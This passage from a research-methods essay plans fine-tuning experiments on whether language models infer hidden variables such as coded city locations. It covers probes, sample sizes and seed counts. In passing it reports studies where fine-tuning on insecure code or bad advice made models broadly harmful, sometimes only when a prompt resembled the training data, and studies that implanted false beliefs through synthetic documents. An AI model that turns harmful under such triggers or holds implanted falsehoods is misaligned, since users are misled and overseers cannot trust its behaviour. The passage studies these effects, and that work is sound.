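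Bad advice on four subjects should also be stronger evidence about the author than the same amount on one. Spreading the bad advice across four subjects made harmful answers more probable than combining four separately trained adapters did, but the comparison reversed when Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of harmless answers. The experiments are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning used a representation that already existed in this one model, but weak evidence that it did so in proportion to the strength of the evidence in the training data.

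Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also leave a general trace in the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that an AI agent could use differences in activations to identify what researchers had fine-tuned a model on. A vector associated with Paris could be such a trace, so an experimenter should check that it is stronger for City 50337 than for other codes.

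### What probes find in implanted claims

A probe can test whether a model represents a claim from fine-tuning the same way it represents what it learned in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied the probes to false claims they had implanted with synthetic documents. For most claims, the probes classified the false version as true and the correct version as false. The main exceptions were the least plausible claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity.

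Claims stated only in the prompt also passed this test, even though models often abandoned them under pressure, so the researchers tried a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 subjects with no implanted claims, and trained probes to separate true from false. Each probe was trained on 59 subjects and tested on the remaining one.

These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and three of the five about recent events before it. Linear probes, at least, apparently could not distinguish plausible implanted claims from real knowledge.

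A detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have detected that. The implanted true claims help rule out other explanations, such as the probes detecting signs of synthetic text or training order.

An experimenter could apply the first kind of probe to "City 50337 is Paris" and "City 50337 is Lyon". If the probe classified only the Paris sentence as true, the model would contain the right information, but it might not use that information to answer questions about food.

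### Acting, representing, using and computing

Tsvilodub and colleagues set a stricter standard by testing each of their four requirements for a Bayesian model separately. In their task, a user has hidden preferences about departure time, flight duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user preferred. An ideal Bayesian assistant can calculate the probability of every possible set of preferences after each round.

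The researchers compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations and the other on the users' actual choices.

| Requirement | Measure | Trained on ideal recommendations | Trained on actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Agreement with the ideal assistant (chance is 0.33) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Representing | Divergence of the decoded belief from the ideal one (0 is perfect) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
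| Using | Correct response to a changed belief (0.50 if the model never responds) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Computing | Agreement when a formula chooses from the decoded belief | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Both models passed the behavioural checks. Neither shuffling the first four rounds nor replacing one of the user's choices with a random one significantly changed their accuracy. Agreement fell with three random choices, as the researchers expected, because the evidence leaves the ideal assistant uncertain. The two models' mistakes differed more. When the first model was wrong, it gave the ideal assistant's second choice a probability of 52% and its last choice 17%, while the other model gave them 48% and 26%.

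To test whether the models use their beliefs, the researchers averaged activations from examples in which the user clearly had a certain preference, such as liking long flights. They then blended this average equally with the existing activations in other conversations. The recommendation should change if the new belief would change the ideal assistant's recommendation, and otherwise stay the same. The first model did this correctly 77% of the time, weighting both cases equally, but the second did little better than a model whose recommendation never changes. Patching in a random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

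The patch had to cover 33 tokens and eight layers. Adding a steering vector instead gave an accuracy of only 0.59, so not every belief is as easy to change with one vector as those in Wang and colleagues' tasks. Patching the upper layers had no effect, although a probe could still read the belief there, so the information was present in those layers but not used.

The first model's beliefs raised the second model's patching accuracy from 0.52 to 0.61, while the second model's beliefs lowered the first's from 0.77 to 0.61. So better beliefs explain only part of the first model's advantage. Applying the formula to the decoded beliefs improved on the first model's own choices by only 0.02, but on the second's by 0.09. The first model was therefore also using nearly all the information the probe could find, while the second was wasting some of it. The researchers concluded that even the first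 model only partly meets the last two requirements. Patching barely worked in versions based on Qwen 2.5 7B.

In all these tests, the prompt contained the evidence about each user. Fine-tuning had taught the models how to use such evidence, but not what any particular user preferred. Blocking different routes through the conversation suggested that the first model collects evidence from all the rounds at once instead of updating a belief after each. A model cannot do this during fine-tuning because it cannot reread earlier documents.

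An equivalent study of evidence in training would need many hidden values, because a training run provides only one ideal belief per hidden item to compare with the model's, while every conversation about flights provides a new one. The experimenter could include 1,000 coins in a single run and vary the number of flips and the proportion of heads separately. Probes could be trained on the activations at the names of 800 coins and tested on the other 200, with no flips in the prompt. Comparing saved copies of the model from before and after a batch of flips would show how far each belief had moved.

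For the third requirement, the experimenter could patch the model's activations for a coin that favours heads into a question about one that favours tails. This should change the model's bets, its stated probability and its answer about which side is favoured. Patching in a random vector of the same length should change none of them. For the fourth, the experimenter could use a formula to calculate the best bets from the decoded beliefs and compare them with the model's bets.

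The probes would need to recover the strength of each belief as well as its content. If they found the same belief, held with the same strength, after seven heads in ten flips as after 700 in 1,000, the model would probably have stored only the frequency of heads.

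## One experiment that combines the tests

An experimenter can run most of the behavioural tests on one set of fine-tuned models and see which explanation fits all the results. The example design below, for the city task, uses illustrative numbers. An experimenter would need a few pilot runs to check that a model can learn from such noisy data.

### Seventy training runs

Each run trains an open-weight model on five codes that stand for Paris, Tokyo, New York, Lagos and São Paulo, with 2,500 documents per code. Each document gives the distance from one code to one known city. *Connecting the Dots* used errors of at most 200 kilometres in these distances, so a few documents were nearly enough to determine the location. Here the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 kilometres, so that evidence builds up slowly enough to measure. All five codes share one list of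 known cities, each at least 3,000 kilometres from every hidden city, so the city names that occur with a code don't reveal its location. The documents omit compass directions because they would reveal too much.

Suppose a rival city lies D kilometres from Paris. If the known cities lie in all directions, each one raises the log-odds on Paris over the rival by an average of about

D² / (4 × 1,000²) nats

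Madrid is about 1,050 kilometres from Paris and Lyon about 390, so an ideal learner starting from even odds would typically reach these odds:

| Known cities per code | Paris over Madrid | Paris over Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 50 | About a million to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 500 | Near certainty | Over 100 million to 1 |

Every code has 2,500 documents at all three levels. With 5 known cities, each distance appears in 500 phrasings, always with the same error. With 500 known cities, each distance appears in only 5 phrasings. The number of independent distances therefore changes while the amount of training stays the same.

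| Training set | Documents about City 50337 | Known cities per code | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Distances from Paris | 5, 50 or 500 | 30 |
| Matched control | The same distances, shuffled among the known cities | 500 | 10 |
| Conflicting, mixed | Half from Paris and half from Tokyo, in random order | 500 | 10 |
| Conflicting, Paris first | The same documents, with the Paris half first | 500 | 10 |
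| Conflicting, Tokyo first | The same documents, with the Tokyo half first | 500 | 10 |

The control needs all 500 known cities because five shuffled distances could fit a real place by chance. In the conflicting sets, Tokyo is the rival to Paris, New York is the rival to Tokyo, and so on around the five cities, so each city is a rival exactly once. The learning rate decays over the whole run without restarting between the halves.

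That makes seven versions of the training data. The experimenter trains a model on each version with each of ten random seeds. The seed sets the code names, known cities, phrasings and starting weights.

After training, every model answers the same questions:

| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| How far is City 50337 from a city absent from training? | Check that the model learned the training task |
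| Which of five dishes is common in City 50337? | Main result |
| Which of the five codes is in France? | Inverse question |
| What city encodes to City 50337? | Reflection question, free answer |
| Is it Paris, Lyon, Marseille, Toulouse or Nice? | Reflection question, to test precision |
| Which dish is common in Paris? | Check for general damage |

The wrong dishes come from Spain, Italy, Denmark and Poland, whose capitals are all more than 1,000 kilometres from Paris. A British dish would be a poor choice because London is closer to Paris than Lyon is. The shuffled-name baseline comes from scoring each code's correct answer on questions about the other four codes.

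### Why the run is the unit of analysis

*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* (Reynolds, 2026) defines an experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment. If all four mice in one cage get drug A and all four in another get drug B, the sample size is two, not eight. A fine-tuning run is like a cage, because the experimenter assigns a training set to the whole run and all the answers come from the same weights.

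In *Connecting the Dots*, each run answered 1,800 questions about food, made from three sets of dishes for each of five cities in all 120 possible orders. Ten runs produced 18,000 answers but only ten independent results, and the researchers rightly calculated their error bars over runs. For R runs with Q questions each, the uncertainty in the average score is roughly

variance = V_run / R + V_answer / (R × Q)

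where V_run is the variance between runs and V_answer the variance of answers within a run. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 and 40 percentage points. Ten runs with 1,800 questions each give a standard error of 3.2 points. One run with 18,000 questions gives 10 points, and further questions can't reduce it. Someone who treated all 18,000 answers as independent would report 0.3 points in both cases.

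This mistake, called pseudoreplication, is common in biology. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) found it in 46% of the animal studies it surveyed. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) demonstrates it in machine learning, partly by deliberately counting two readings of the same trained run as independent. The same average difference was statistically significant under this count but not under the correct one.

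For the main result, the experimenter therefore reduces each run to one number, the average log-odds of the correct dish across the five codes, and subtracts the control run's number from that of the structured run with the same seed. If the two kinds of training were equivalent, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all ten pairs favour the structured run would be

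(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001

The probability of getting at least nine of the ten by chance would be 11/1,024, or about 0.01, and for at least eight it would be about 0.055. With only four pairs, even a perfect result would have a probability of 1/16 by chance. The count doesn't reflect the size of the differences, so the experimenter should report that as well.

### How many runs are enough

Results vary between seeds much more in some experiments than in others. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on four versions of its training data, with five seeds each. The amplified version shifted a grammatical preference by 0.73 on average (standard deviation 0.07) and the control by 0.03 (standard deviation 0.03), so any one of the seeds would have led to the right conclusion.

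In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), by contrast, one model's accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points between seeds, more than it changed with any revision to the data or training recipe. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found both small and large variation among standard language tasks. With five seeds, the standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.3 points on one task and 4.3 on another.

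Experiments on latent variables have used more runs when the effect was harder to detect. *Connecting the Dots* used 10 GPT-3.5 runs and 5 GPT-4 runs for the cities, but 24 and 8 for the coins, where a bias of 0.7 was hard to distinguish from one of 0.8. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used 20 to 30 seeds to measure the small effect of their reliability tags.

For paired runs, the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% level is about

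n ≈ 7.8 × (s / Δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Ten pairs are enough if Δ is about as large as s, but an effect half that size needs more than 30. Ten seeds are therefore reasonable for the food question but probably too few for a mild order effect. Pairing helps by giving both runs the same codes, phrasings and known cities. It can't remove the randomness of training itself.

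### From results to explanations

The table lists the main patterns that could emerge and an extra training arm that would help decide between the explanations for each.

| Result | Possible explanations | Further arm |
|---|---|---|
| Name and dish are right, improve with more known cities, and beat the control | Latent inference | Hide Lyon instead of Paris. A model that relies on fame will still answer "Paris" |
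| Only the distances are right | A stored table, or a location that the model uses only for distances | Train on the plain statement "City 50337 is Paris". If the dish is still wrong, the food question is too hard |
| Dish is right, name is wrong | The model has identified the city but can't state it, or has identified only the country | Add documents that name the cities behind other codes |
| Name is right, dish is wrong | A separate link to the name, or difficulty getting from any code to a dish | Train on the plain statement. If the dish is then right, the separate link is more likely |
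| The control does as well as the structured runs | Fame, or the range of distances | Shuffle the distances among the codes. If the success disappears, the range was the clue |
| The structured runs beat the control, but more known cities make no difference | The effect depends on the amount of training, not the evidence | Use 500 known cities with one phrasing each. If the effect shrinks, training matters |
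| Name and dish are right without conflict, but the later city wins in both orders | Latent inference with too much weight on recent evidence, or forgetting | Add a code that appears only in the first half, without conflict |
| Some runs succeed completely and others fail | The outcome depends on the seed, or some runs stopped too early | Train the same seeds for longer |

The results are hardest to interpret when the model gives the right dish but the wrong city name. Adding documents such as "City 20418 is Oslo" would teach the model to answer naming questions without revealing anything about City 50337. If it then answered "Paris", it had probably identified the city all along, but if it named Lyon or Marseille just as often, it had probably identified only the country. The control needs the same extra documents because practice in naming cities could make famous names more likely for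 every code.

If the name and dish change together and the model shows strong recency, the result still supports the claim that the model acts on the latent variable, but it counts against approximate Bayesian updating. The extra code in the first half helps the experimenter check whether forgetting caused the recency instead.

### Choices that can create or hide the effect

Training on too few phrasings can make a model overfit to one template and fail on new questions. *Connecting the Dots* generated many paraphrases to avoid this. This experiment uses one pool of 500 phrasings for every level of evidence, so variety in phrasing can't explain a difference between the levels.

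Including the system prompt from training can suggest the answer, but leaving it out can hide what the model has learned. In *Connecting the Dots*, the GPS instruction in the system prompt made "Paris" a more natural answer than it would have been for an unexplained number. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no harmful answers under the standard test, but gave a substantial number on two of eight questions when the system prompt resembled the original coding data. The experimenter should ask the city questions both with and without the GPS instruction and decide in advance which version counts as the main result.

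Adapter placement also matters, as Wang and colleagues found on the city task, so the experimenter should choose a layer in pilot runs on other cities and use that layer for all 70 runs.

Stopping when the model has learned the training task could also hide the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and tested them throughout training. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, and its broader harmful behaviour appeared only after that. In GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the harmful effect and only 2.3% of the task performance. Latent inference might not appear late, but the experimenter should still test every run at several steps. These steps should be fixed, because choosing the most favourable one for each run would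 bias the result.

Choosing the best questions after seeing the results is a similar problem. Schreiber and Goldstein note that in the original research on emergent misalignment, the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers selected for their interesting answers, but only 6% on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance. If an experimenter tries ten independent formats with no real effect, the chance that at least one reaches the 5% significance level is about 40%. Reporting only the best run also inflates the result. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many runs scored substantially higher than the average run.

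Small differences between training sets can also be mistaken for effects of training order. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated bad and good financial advice in both orders. The good advice seemed to reverse the model's harmful behaviour within 40 examples and keep it from returning, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and bad advice could make the model harmful again. The city documents avoid this problem because all the training sets use the same sentence templates.

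Several of these checks are impossible with a closed fine-tuning service. OpenAI's service, for instance, did not give Schreiber and Goldstein access to models saved partway through training. With open weights, the experimenter can choose the adapter, save the model at fixed steps and measure very small probabilities.

### Predictions to fix before training

Before the first run, the experimenter should write down the model, layer, learning rate, testing steps, question wording, seeds and rules for excluding failed runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compared two kinds of network, fixed its three pilot seeds and a rule for generating 27 more before any run started, so nobody could later replace a seed that gave disappointing results.

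Reynolds recommends choosing one primary outcome and preferring a continuous measure to a yes-or-no one, because it needs a smaller sample. Here that is the log-odds of the correct dish with 500 known cities, at the last testing step and with the GPS instruction in the prompt. If the models infer the hidden cities, the predictions are:

1. The structured run beats its control in at least nine of the ten pairs.
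2. The log-odds of the French dish have clearly risen by 50 known cities, while those of Paris over Lyon rise mostly between 50 and 500.
3. The French dish is more probable for City 50337 than for the other four codes.
4. When a model names the wrong city, its choice of dish tends to fit that city. A model that answers "Madrid" should favour the Spanish dish.
5. In the conflicting runs, the name and the dish favour the same city.

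If the first prediction fails, success on another question should count only as a reason to run a new experiment. The order of the evidence needs a separate prediction, because latent inference is compatible with a recency effect. Approximate Bayesian updating predicts only a small difference between the two orders, and the experimenter has to set a limit on that difference in advance. One possible limit is a quarter of the difference between the structured runs for Paris and those for Tokyo, measured as the log-odds of the French dish over the Japanese one. If ten seeds are too few to tell whether the difference between orders is above or below the limit, the result is undecided and the order runs need more seeds.
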